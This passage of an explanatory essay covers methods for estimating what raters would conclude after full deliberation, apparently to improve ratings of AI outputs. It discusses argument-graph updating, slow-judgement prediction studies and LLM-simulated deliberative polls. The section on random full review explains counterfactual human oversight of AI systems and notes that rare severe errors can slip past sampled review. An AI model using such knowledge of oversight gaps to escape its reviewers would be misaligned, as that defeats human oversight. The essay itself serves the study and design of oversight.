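For example, suppose half of the relevant sub-jury accepts the prosecutor's reply. Among users who believe in both the confession and the retraction, 77% of those who accept the reply vote guilty, as do 65% of those who reject it. The average for this group is 71%, which replaces the 65% in the earlier calculation and raises the overall estimate from 66.8% to 69.7%. The reply therefore reverses a little under half of the drop caused by the retraction.

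A thread of ten premises needs only eleven conditional shares, but the groups that supply them shrink with every step. If 80% of users accept each premise and go on to vote on the next, about 16 of the original 150 will reach the end of the thread. If 15% go on each time, about three will be left after two steps.

Deliberati has not finished the method for several separate threads under the same claim. In its example, an empty tank and a flat battery are each good reasons to think that a car won't start, but if the tank is empty, the battery makes no difference. This is hard because we can't learn how the two problems combine from people who have considered only one of them. The gap is serious for ratings of AI outputs, since a long answer may receive a dozen unrelated criticisms. Deliberati also excludes circular arguments, in which two claims support each other, because the calculation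 would never end.

### When the assumptions fail

Jeffrey's rule works only if $P(A\mid B)$ and $P(A\mid\neg B)$ stay the same when belief in $B$ changes. In the trial, the 50% guilty rate comes from users who doubted the confession from the start. The formula applies that rate to users who believed the confession and would doubt it only after hearing about the forgery. These users may well have a different guilty rate.

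Suppose all 150 users in the first group learn about the forgery, and 15 still believe in the confession. Of the other 135, 50 never believed in it and 85 stopped believing when they learned about the forgery. If those 85 vote guilty at the same 50% rate as the original doubters, the overall share of guilty votes is 53%, as the formula predicts. If 70% of them still vote guilty, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about the verdict, the share is about 64%. There is no way to tell from the original votes which would happen, because people cast them before anyone had stopped believing in the confession.

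The causal order might also be the reverse of what Deliberati assumes. Some users may have decided that the defendant was guilty because they disliked her, and then accepted the confession because it suited them. If that explained the whole association between the two votes, news of the forgery would change what people think about the confession but not their verdict, and 70% would still vote guilty. Deliberati acknowledges this possibility and notes that votes taken before and after each piece of evidence is shown could sometimes reveal the causal order. However, it considers such votes unnecessary and assumes that the reasons people gave led to their verdicts.

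That assumption suits Deliberati's aim of finding what it calls the group's "justified opinion", the verdict that the stated reasons support. But if 70% of the fully informed users would vote guilty, a developer who used 53% to predict their votes would be wrong by 17 points.

The method also assumes that the forgery affects the verdict only through belief in the confession, which statisticians call conditional independence. Deliberati draws this as a chain, $J \to B \to A$, where $J$ is taking part in the second group, $B$ is belief in the confession and $A$ is the verdict. But a forged signature also suggests that somebody is framing the defendant, which could make people doubt the rest of the prosecution's case. If only 30% of the people who learned about the forgery and rejected the confession voted guilty, the estimate would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 35%. Similarly, raters who find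 out that a chatbot invented a source may lose trust in the whole answer, including parts that never depended on that source.

The platform could at least test this assumption easily by asking the second group to vote on the verdict too. Asking ten people would reveal only a large discrepancy, but asking a hundred would reveal a moderate one.

Sorting arguments into premise and warrant arguments is also difficult. The retraction is supposed to affect only how much the confession counts, but it is also evidence that there was a confession, so it may persuade some doubters that there was one. The formula leaves this out because $h(B)$ comes from a sub-jury that may never have heard about the retraction. Many real comments also contain both kinds of argument. A critic can write that the page has no traffic figures and that August figures would prove nothing anyway. The platform would have to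 split this comment into two arguments before calculating anything.

### Evidence scattered across voters

Deliberati lets the ten users in the second group overrule the 150 in the first on whether the defendant signed. That is reasonable if the ten know everything relevant that the 150 knew. But if some of the 150 had read that a notary watched her sign, and this never came up in the second group, the meta-reasoner does not take it into account.

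Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyse the general problem of voters who hold different evidence. They assume that one of two options is correct. In the simplest version of their model, each piece of evidence is a number, positive if it favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. Each voter adds up the numbers they have and votes for the option the total favours. The benchmark is the "efficient" opinion, which is based on all the evidence anyone in the group has, with each piece counted once. It resembles an informed vote, except that everyone weighs the evidence in the same way.

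Consider three voters and three pieces of evidence, worth +2, +1 and −4. The first voter has only the +2, the second has the +2 and the +1, and the third has only the −4. The first option wins by two votes to one, but the evidence adds up to −1, so the second option has the better support. The majority goes wrong for two reasons:

- It overcounts widespread evidence. The +2 influences two votes, although it is a single piece of evidence.
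- It neglects differences in the strength of people's evidence. The third voter has stronger evidence than either of the others, but still gets only one vote.

If the voters talk, and the first learns about the +1 while the other two learn everything, the second option wins two to one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's third failure is to neglect evidence that is informative only in combination. They adapt an example in which a group should accept a political candidate only if her position lies between −10 and 10 on a left-right scale. Suppose one voter's information puts her at −15 and another's puts her at 15. Each would reject her as an extremist. But if both sources are equally noisy, the best estimate is that she is in the centre, and a voter with both pieces of information would accept her. More formally, let $\text{info}(e)$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence $e$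 is if the first option is correct than if the second is. Two pieces of evidence are complementary when

$$\text{info}(e_1,e_2)\neq \text{info}(e_1)+\text{info}(e_2)$$

The meta-reasoner largely avoids the first two failures within a thread. The forgery counts once however many people have heard about it, and the meta-reasoner bases its estimate about the confession on the group that discussed it. Complementary evidence is harder to capture. Suppose one group of raters learns that the council's page links to an annual report, and another learns that the report contains the traffic figure. Neither group would conclude that the citation leads to support for the answer, but someone who knew both facts would. The update passes on each group's conclusion without the facts behind it, so it can miss what those facts imply together.

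An actual discussion does better here. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if people keep the evidence they already have and no new evidence turns up, deliberation can only reduce the number of complementary combinations that some voters are missing. Deliberation can still make the majority less accurate. In simulations with nine voters and five sources of evidence, this happened when people rarely shared what they knew but readily absorbed what others said. One misleading item could then reach everyone while the evidence against it stayed private. The majority also became less accurate in some cases where certain evidence was much easier to share or absorb than the rest, and in some where each voter started with different evidence. In all three kinds of case, this happened because widespread evidence was overcounted.

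The meta-reasoner is partly protected against this because it does not give a claim extra weight for being well known. But it can use only what people post, so if the only criticism on the page is striking but misleading, the meta-reasoner will rely on it just as people do.

Adding voters does not make up for a lack of discussion. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, each person had a 20% chance of starting with each of five pieces of evidence. Without deliberation, the majority was less accurate than the efficient opinion at every group size, but when people deliberated, the gap disappeared as the group grew. Accuracy then approached about 87%, the limit set by the evidence. A developer who collects more first votes from raters who each know one part of the case should therefore not expect the total to approach the informed vote.

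### The Global Brain algorithm

A working platform would have to make these calculations from ordinary votes and replies. Social Protocols' *Process Card*, dated May 2024, describes Global Brain, a prototype algorithm meant to do this. The algorithm takes a stream of vote events as input and does not use the text of the posts. Each event records who voted, whether the vote was up or down, when it was cast, which post it was on, and which post that one was replying to.

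For each post, Global Brain estimates the informed upvote probability, which is the probability that a user would upvote the post after considering every comment and reply beneath it. For each comment, it estimates how much more or less likely users are to upvote the post if they have voted on that comment. It also scores posts for ranking and identifies a "critical thread" of arguments that change people's minds and change them back. The platform can then show people the comments that matter most, which should bring their actual votes closer to the informed estimate.

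The algorithm ignores the text, so a platform could apply it to almost any discussion with nested replies without sorting comments into premise and warrant arguments. But it relies heavily on who chose to vote on what. It counts anyone who has voted on a comment as having considered it, so Global Brain faces the same selection bias as the table of 1,000 users. Another problem is that the card assumes people upvote a post to draw attention to it, while the intended use is checking facts. A user might want others to see a claim without being sure that it is true.

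The card also describes the algorithm as a way to measure misinformation, which it defines as information that moves users further from the informed consensus. By that definition, a true comment counts as misinformation if the estimated consensus is wrong and the comment moves people toward the truth.

Some of Global Brain's stated limits matter particularly for ratings of AI outputs. It does not currently cover questions of preference, but a vote on a chatbot's answer usually mixes facts with taste. It needs several votes from each user, partly because it uses matrix factorisation, a statistical technique, to correct for ideological bias. It also needs people to comment on the output and vote on one another's comments, but most rating tasks collect only a choice between two responses.

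The card's only evaluation is a statement that agent-based simulations, in which simple programs stand in for users, gave the expected results. These simulations can reveal mistakes in the calculation, but they provide little evidence about whether people respond to arguments as the model assumes. Social Protocols suggests testing whether groups of people or language models do better than individuals on problems with known answers, such as chess moves, mathematics, or a scientific paper with known flaws. On its funding page, it says it is using a prototype platform, Jabble, to test and improve the algorithm, but gives no results. It does not appear to have published a test with real users since.

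Researchers could test whether the algorithm predicts informed votes by choosing a discussion short enough for one person to read and showing all of it to a random sample. They could then compare the sample's votes with an estimate from other groups that had each seen only part. If they also asked the sample about each claim along the way, they could see whether a wrong estimate came from the beliefs about the claims or from the assumed connection between those beliefs and the final vote. Testing whether the group reached the truth would require problems with known answers.

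## Predicting careful judgements from quick ones

A platform that cannot show every argument to every rater can ask a few raters for a full review, in which they research an output, discuss it with others and then vote again. Each review may take hours, so the platform can run only a few, but it already has many first votes. If first votes help predict the results of reviews, a model can learn the relationship from the reviewed cases and predict the results for the rest.

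For the answer about the congestion charge, the model might receive the text, the first votes and a record of who cast them. It would predict how a rater would vote after spending an afternoon reading the council's traffic reports. This method doesn't require anyone to sort the discussion into premises and warrants, or to log who read which comment.

A full review only approximates the informed vote. Reviewers may find evidence that nobody has posted, which is outside the set $A$ of available arguments, or they may run out of time before they consider everything in $A$. If specialists do the reviews, the model learns to predict how specialists vote rather than how ordinary raters would.

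*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes this division of labour for online forums. A trusted moderator judges a few comments, and a model learns to predict the moderator's judgement of the others from ordinary users' votes. The model uses the votes as evidence instead of simply adding them up, so a user who reliably disagrees with the moderator is as useful as one who reliably agrees. Someone with several fake accounts could exploit this by voting in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide, waiting for the model to learn the pattern, and then repeating it on a comment they want hidden.

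### The 2018 slow-judgement study

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict people's slow judgements from quick ones. The team, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, collected more than 25,000 probability judgements from over 800 volunteers. In one task, people estimated whether a quantity was below some threshold, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. Everyone gave a quick answer and then had two chances to revise it:

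| | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement, cumulative limit | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium judgement | 75 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Slow judgement | 255 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The algorithms had to predict each person's own slow judgement, whether or not it was correct. The researchers had a slow judgement for every quick one, so they hid most of the slow ones during training to imitate a platform that could collect only a few. In the hardest version, the algorithms saw slow judgements for just 3% of person-question pairs.

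Two of the algorithms were standard forms of collaborative filtering, which recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. One used nearest neighbours, and the other used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find a few underlying patterns in the answers. Two neural networks learned a numerical description of each person and question and used it to predict how the answer would change over time, though one could predict only linear changes. The last algorithm, a hierarchical Bayesian regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, without using information about who had answered or what the question was about.

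For comparison, the researchers added a rule that always predicted 50% and two "clairvoyant" models that had access to the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would be right and completely certain. The other predicted the average answer people give to true statements if the statement was true, and the average they give to false statements if it was false. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Predicting 70% for someone who settles on 90% gives a squared error of 0.04.

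| Method | Estimation, all slow judgements | Estimation, 3% | Political, all slow judgements | Political, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Straight-line neural network | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
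| Clairvoyant, certain | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant, average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

When trained on all the slow judgements, the regression had 29% lower error on estimation questions than always predicting 50%. When trained on only 3% of them, its error was still 17% lower, so quick judgements made up for many of the missing slow ones. On political claims, the improvement was only 10% with all the slow judgements and 7% with 3% of them.

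These scores may understate what a platform could achieve. For 80% of the test cases, the researchers removed the same person's quick answer from the training data, and they always removed the medium one. The algorithms therefore mostly had to predict someone's slow judgement from what other people thought, whereas a platform would usually have the rater's own first vote.

The certain clairvoyant did far worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. Knowing the truth helped only when combined with knowing how people tend to respond to it. The clairvoyant that used average answers beat every ordinary algorithm on political claims, and Evans and colleagues concluded that a strong language and reasoning model could improve the predictions. On estimation questions, though, the regression beat this clairvoyant when all the slow judgements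 were available, so other people's answers to a question were then a better guide than the correct answer.

### Why the dataset was unsuitable

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were probably not a good test of the idea. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. People could stop whenever they liked, so a "slow" judgement might have taken less than half a minute.

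A pilot study with paid online workers had already found that extra time helped less on political claims than on estimation questions. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of workshop slides by Evans, reports that accuracy on estimation questions rose from 59% for the quickest judgements to 79% for the slowest, but only from 56% to 65% on political claims. Squared error on the political claims tended to get worse with more time, because people's confidence grew more than their accuracy justified. A platform that treats the slowest vote as the best one would therefore train its model to predict some of that overconfidence.

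The main study also had too few answers from each person, with a median of five questions per task. The researchers looked for differences in skill by ranking people by their accuracy on half the data and checking the ranking against the other half. They couldn't rule out that the top two-thirds were equally skilled. Collaborative filtering relies on stable differences between people, so it had little useful data to learn from. The answers also carried little information because many questions were so easy that people were nearly certain, or so hard that they stayed close to 50%.

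For ratings of AI outputs, the most serious problem was that the algorithms could not use the questions' wording. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models the researchers tried were hard to train without overfitting (learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones). Nearly every chatbot output is new, and an algorithm that relies entirely on other people's answers has no information about a new question.

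Evans and colleagues suggested harder tasks in which each extra minute of work improves the answer a little, along with practice questions and more answers per person. They also suggested recording the steps people take while deliberating, such as web searches, to help anyone who wants to simulate the discussion. They recommended questions whose answers depend partly on the person answering. They had tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. That task was probably the closest of theirs to rating a chatbot, where a full review could change a rater's mind about the facts without changing their taste.

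### What language models changed

Current language models can interpret questions they have never seen, which removes much of the difficulty with wording. The practical question is then how to divide a budget between quick votes and reviews. In the 2017 pilot, Evans compared two ways of spending the same amount on human work, and models did better when more of it went to slower judgements.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with language models. They trained Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions about reading, science and everyday situations, first on unreliable labels and then on correct ones. They assumed that an unreliable label cost a tenth as much as a correct one. When the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels, buying only unreliable ones worked best. A mixture worked best when it could buy 256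 to 512, and from about 1,024 upwards unreliable labels were no longer worth buying.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam-style questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence for this pattern weak, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for GPT-4o mini.

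If the same holds for informed votes, a developer with a strong model might need only a few hundred reviews and could do without most of the first votes. But the unreliable labels came from small language models rather than hurried people. The large models also seem to have been able to answer many of the questions already, so a few examples were enough to show them the task. They may have no comparable ability to predict how a particular group of raters would vote after a long discussion. Hurried raters may also share mistakes that small models do not make, such as favouring irrelevant citations.

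Language models have also come closer to the reasoner that Evans and colleagues wanted. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents an AI system for predicting events and reports results on the ForecastBench test that are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. These results are evidence of skill at predicting events, but they don't show how well such a system would predict raters' conclusions, and the clairvoyant models illustrate how different the two can be.

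### Random full review

A developer who can pay for 200 reviews has to choose which cases to review, and the cases that are hardest for the model seem a natural choice. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the goal as a system that recognises unfamiliar cases and might ask a person for guidance. *Venire* (2024) presents a similar tool for Reddit, which predicts how each of a forum's moderators would handle a case and recommends a vote by several of them when it predicts that they will disagree. Mallen and Belrose tried buying correct labels for the questions on which their model was least certain, and this helped slightly at some budgets.

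Hard cases may be the most useful for training, but a model's accuracy on them is a biased estimate of its overall accuracy. If only hard cases are checked, the model could be badly wrong about cases it finds easy and nobody would find out.

Random full review avoids this. The model makes a prediction for every case, and the developer then picks a few cases at random for full review and scores the model only on those. Since any case might be picked, the model can score well only by predicting well on all of them.

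The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines an autonomous system that consults a person about perhaps 0.001% of its decisions. For each decision, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. Because consultations are so rare, the person can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds. Christiano notes that a group, or even a whole democracy, could take the person's place. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes the $50,000 grant Christiano received to study the approach, which he called counterfactual human oversight.

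Christiano gives the statistical argument in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the lottery takes place after the system has made its decision, and the system cannot predict the result, then the cases that people review cannot differ noticeably from the cases they don't. A system that does well on the reviewed cases must also do well on the others. He recommends continuing the lottery while the system is in use, because old reviews become less relevant as circumstances change. A developer who releases a new chatbot would need new reviews for the same reason.

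The argument concerns typical performance, so it does not rule out rare but severe errors. If the model is badly wrong about one output in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that a review of 200 random outputs will include none of these errors.

Reviewers also have to reach their conclusions independently of the model. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that builds on Christiano's idea, warns about self-fulfilling predictions. If reviewers saw that the model predicted 62% of raters would approve an answer, some might become more inclined to approve it, and the model would look more accurate than it was.

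Christiano suggested testing whether people or machines are better at predicting the result of a long deliberation. The second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial with human predictors. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each after roughly 45 minutes of research. The organisers randomly chose eight of the ten claims, and she spent a total of six hours researching them.

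Forecasters recruited through the organisers' network averaged a score of about −0.5, roughly what someone would get for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Online crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates both scored about −4, which is like giving the event a 5% chance. The network forecasters' average prediction was therefore a much better guide to her considered view than her own first impression, but the crowdworkers' was not. The network forecasters may have done better than she did partly because her first estimates were too narrow and averaging several forecasts corrected for that.

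The trial was too small to support firm conclusions, and the organisers call it an exploration rather than an experiment. Van Nostrand saw the sources forecasters had found, though not their opinions or probabilities, so their work may have influenced the conclusions they were trying to predict. By the organisers' estimate, a forecast from the 19 people in their network cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The method saves money only if predictions cost much less than reviews, as they would with a trained model. *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) had proposed a similar progression, in which people would first predict the results of intensive evaluations and AI systems would do so later.

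### Correcting the average

Random reviews can also correct the model's estimate of the informed share. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many predictions with a few trusted measurements. Suppose a developer has $N$ cases without reviews and $m$ randomly chosen cases with them. Each case is one rater's vote on one output. Let $X$ be what the model knows about a case, $f(X)$ its prediction and $Y$ the vote after a full review. The estimate is

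$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average error on the reviewed cases. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. If the first vote serves as the prediction, the formula is almost the same as the one that gave 58.5% in the murder trial, except that the cases are now chosen by lottery.

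Suppose the model predicts an informed share of 62% across 20,000 votes. The developer draws 200 more cases at random and pays for full reviews. The share after review is nine points lower than the model predicted for those cases, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9, or 53%.

Its standard error depends on how much the model's errors vary from case to case, which the formula below writes as $\sigma_{Y-f}$, and on how much the predictions themselves vary, written as $\sigma_f$:

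$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

With an error spread of 0.4, the first part is 0.4 divided by the square root of 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The second part is negligible because there are so many predictions. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 47% to 59%. Without the model, an estimate from the 200 reviews would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the developer would need about 310 reviews, roughly 110 more, to match the precision of the combined estimate.

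The method gives valid intervals no matter how bad the model is, but a bad model can make them wider. If the error spread were 0.6, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions according to their quality.

The formula also assumes that the model has not learned from the reviews used to correct it. A model that had memorised all 200 would show no error on them, and the estimate would go back to 62%. The developer could train on half the reviews and use the other half for the correction, but that leaves fewer of the already scarce reviews for each. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the reviews into groups and train several models, each without one of the groups. They calculate the correction from each model's errors on the group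 left out of its training, so every review is used for both training and correction. They find that this gives more precise estimates than splitting the data once.

Most importantly, the reviewed cases must represent the rest. If the developer reviewed only outputs that had drawn complaints, the nine-point error might apply only to those. The developer can review difficult cases more often, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the formula weights the errors accordingly. Dropouts are harder to deal with. Selection bias returns if 50 of the 200 raters refuse to spend an afternoon on traffic reports.

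Even with perfect random selection, the correction applies to the average, not to each case. Suppose the model overestimates approval by 30 points for the 30% of outputs with irrelevant citations, and is right on average about the others. The average error is nine points. Subtracting nine from every prediction would correct the average, but it would leave predictions for the outputs with irrelevant citations 21 points too high and make the others nine points too low on average.

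Subtracting the same amount from every prediction also leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so a developer who uses the predictions to choose the better of two answers would make the same choices as before. To do better, the developer could calculate a separate correction for outputs with irrelevant citations. About 60 of the 200 reviews would concern these outputs, which gives a standard error of about five points if the error spread is still 0.4. Finer divisions would leave even fewer reviews in each group, and no number of groups would determine how a particular rater would vote on a particular answer.

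The formula also treats the reviews as correct by definition. Suppose a mistake in the council's annual report leads reviewers to approve answers they would otherwise reject, raising the reviewed share by ten points. The estimate will be 53% when it should be 43%. With 10,000 reviews, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be ten points too high. Longer reviews might expose the mistake if reviewers can find a better source, but not if they have no way to check the claim.

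## Simulating the deliberation with language models

Predicting full reviews from first votes still means paying people for some reviews. A language model might replace those people too, by playing each rater and deliberating in their place. The procedure copies a deliberative poll:

1. A researcher takes a real respondent's record, with details such as age, occupation and party, and instructs a language model to answer as that person. Researchers call the result an agent.
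2. The researcher asks the agent the question privately.
3. The agent receives the briefing and answers again.
4. Several agents form a group. Each one in turn reads the discussion so far and adds a comment, usually for a few rounds.
5. Every agent answers the question once more.

The final share of agents in favour is the estimate of the informed share. For the answer about the congestion charge, each agent would stand for one rater, and the briefing would include the critic's report that the cited page has no traffic figures.

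Let $p_0$ be the real first-vote share and $p_1$ the real informed share, and let $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ be the corresponding shares among the agents. The error in the estimate is then

$$\hat p_1-p_1=(\hat p_0-p_0)+\big[(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)-(p_1-p_0)\big]$$

The agents therefore need to start with the right opinions and change them by the right amount. Errors in these can cancel out, so a correct final share is weak evidence on its own that either is right. The arguments also have to cause the change. If the agents would have drifted the same way without hearing any arguments, a match with one real poll is no reason to expect a match with the next, and a developer could not use the simulation to predict how raters would react to a new critique.

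### The Shin-Kori poll

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against a real deliberative poll. In that poll, held in 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were more than a quarter complete. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

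The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. After reading a short summary of each side's case, the agents debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

There were two comparison conditions. In the "sealed monologue", each agent also spoke three times but saw only its own comments. In the other, the agents debated as before, but the prompt for an agent's first comment stated which side the real respondent had taken in the first survey. The table gives the percentage who chose to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

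| | Before briefing | After briefing | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real first answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
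| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The first two columns come from the ordinary debate runs. The researchers repeated those surveys for each condition, with slightly different results.

Only Claude Haiku's agents started within the panel's margin of error. The profiles carried some information. In 21 comparisons where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put the groups in the right order 17 to 21 times, depending on the model. But the agents' level of support within a group was off by 10 to 32 points on average.

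The simulations reproduced the changes in opinion no better. The briefing slightly raised the panel's support for resuming construction, but it lowered support among the agents of every model except DeepSeek. After the briefing, support among the GPT-6 Luna and Qwen agents was close to the panel's, but it had started too high and then fallen. After the debate, a majority of each of the six models' agents favoured halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it.

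Using the panel's first-vote share as the estimate, with no simulation, would have missed the final share by 2.2 points. The closest simulated debate, GPT-4.1 mini's, missed by 10.1. Adding the change in share during each model's debate to the panel's real starting share gives an almost exact 58.9% for DeepSeek, but 32.5% for GPT-6 Luna and 11% for Qwen. Nobody could have known in advance to trust DeepSeek, whose agents had started 28 points too low.

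The percentages in the table leave out undecided panelists, so the panel's share looks stable and "no change" looks like a better prediction than it was. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end, and support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel. When Jang and colleagues let the agents reserve judgement, 67% of GPT-6 Luna's agents did so at first and none did after the debate, whereas 27% of Claude Haiku's agents were still undecided at the end. To match the panel's final three-way split, 13% to 29% of the agents would have had to answer differently, depending on the model.

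Telling agents their respondents' real first answers brought every model's final share closer to the panel's. This was mostly because the agents took the side they were told, and an agent that repeats its respondent's first vote adds no information to that vote. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the agents who were told an answer had chosen the opposite side after the briefing, and 88% to 100% of those agents finished on the side they were told.

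The test put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. Each agent received only five facts about a person and two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the real participants spent three days with experts and moderators. The case for halting construction may also have been more forceful in the summaries than in the panel's materials. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They could compare only overall shares because the organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys.

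### Movement without an argument

If debate had caused the agents to change their minds, preventing them from seeing one another's comments should have made a large difference. In the Shin-Kori test, it changed the final share by at most nine points. The final share was closer to the real panel's with debate than with monologue for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek, and further away for the other four models.

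Jang and colleagues found much the same in separate debates on Korean environmental and family policy. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in a debate, compared with 39% to 44% in a monologue. Groups of six GPT-6 Sol agents ended with similar splits on six of seven questions, whether all six had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. Other agents' comments had some effect, since a group's debate and monologue results differed more than two runs of the same monologue did. For GPT-6 Sol, though, most of that effect came from the one question on which its agents had initially been closely divided.

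A person thinking alone can also change their mind, so a change of opinion in a monologue isn't necessarily a fault. A deeper problem is that a language model has probably seen most of the arguments about nuclear power in training. It may be unable to simulate someone who hasn't heard them, in which case its "before" and "after" answers don't mean what a person's would. Ratings of AI outputs might be a fairer test, because they can depend on facts the model is unlikely to have seen in training, such as that a particular link leads to payment instructions.

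Still, some of the movement had nothing to do with arguments. Without a reminder of their starting position, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides in the policy debates. When one line in the first prompt stated that position, the figure fell to between 0% and 27%. Prompt wording also affected initial opinions. When Jang and colleagues gave the Shin-Kori plant a fictional name and removed the date, GPT-6 Luna's initial support for resuming construction fell from 69.5% to 43.2%. They did this because all six models knew the real panel's recommendation, but the change brought no model more than two points closer to the panel's final share.

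The agents also reacted strangely to the source of an argument. Jang and colleagues gave each agent one argument against its current position and varied only the label:

| Model | No source | An expert | Another participant | The agent's own last comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 74.5% | 33.5% | 18.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 76.3% | 57.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% | 41.6% | 19.5% | 90.6% |
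| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 37.3% | 21.5% | 9.8% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 18.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 42.4% | 16.3% | 11.2% | 84.9% |

The figures are the percentages of agents who moved to the side the argument supported. With all six models, agents found an argument less convincing because an expert made it. People also care who is speaking, but it would be odd for them to react this way.

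### Reversed speeches in the European Parliament

Another way to test sensitivity to arguments is to reverse them. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave each agent the speeches in which political group representatives had explained their positions, with names and parties removed.

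The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, predicted the members' votes with a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666. The researchers then had the same model rewrite every speech to take the opposite side, using only the information in the original. Annotators checked one rewritten speech for each proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 had changed sides.

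With no member's identity in the prompt, the larger Llama model had voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, but with the reversed speeches it voted for 32. The smaller Llama model went from 46 to 38. Two Qwen models, one of them larger than either Llama, did not change any votes.

The Llama models respond only a little to what they read. About two-thirds of the original speeches supported the proposals, so after the reversal about two-thirds opposed them. A voter who followed the majority of speakers would have rejected most of the proposals, but the larger Llama model still approved 68% of them. That might be reasonable if the rewritten speeches were weaker, since they had to make the opposite case from the same facts. The totals also don't show whether a model weighed the arguments or counted the speeches on each side.

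When Kreutner and colleagues gave the larger Llama model the members' identities, its F1 score was 0.772 with the original speeches and 0.753 with the reversed ones. National party was the most useful fact for predicting a vote. That is realistic for politicians, most of whom know their party's position before the debate starts. In a simulation of raters, the same pattern would suggest that the agents' profiles determined their votes and the arguments hardly mattered. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently, though the Shin-Kori agents were newer and also had problems.

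### Predicting one person's change of mind

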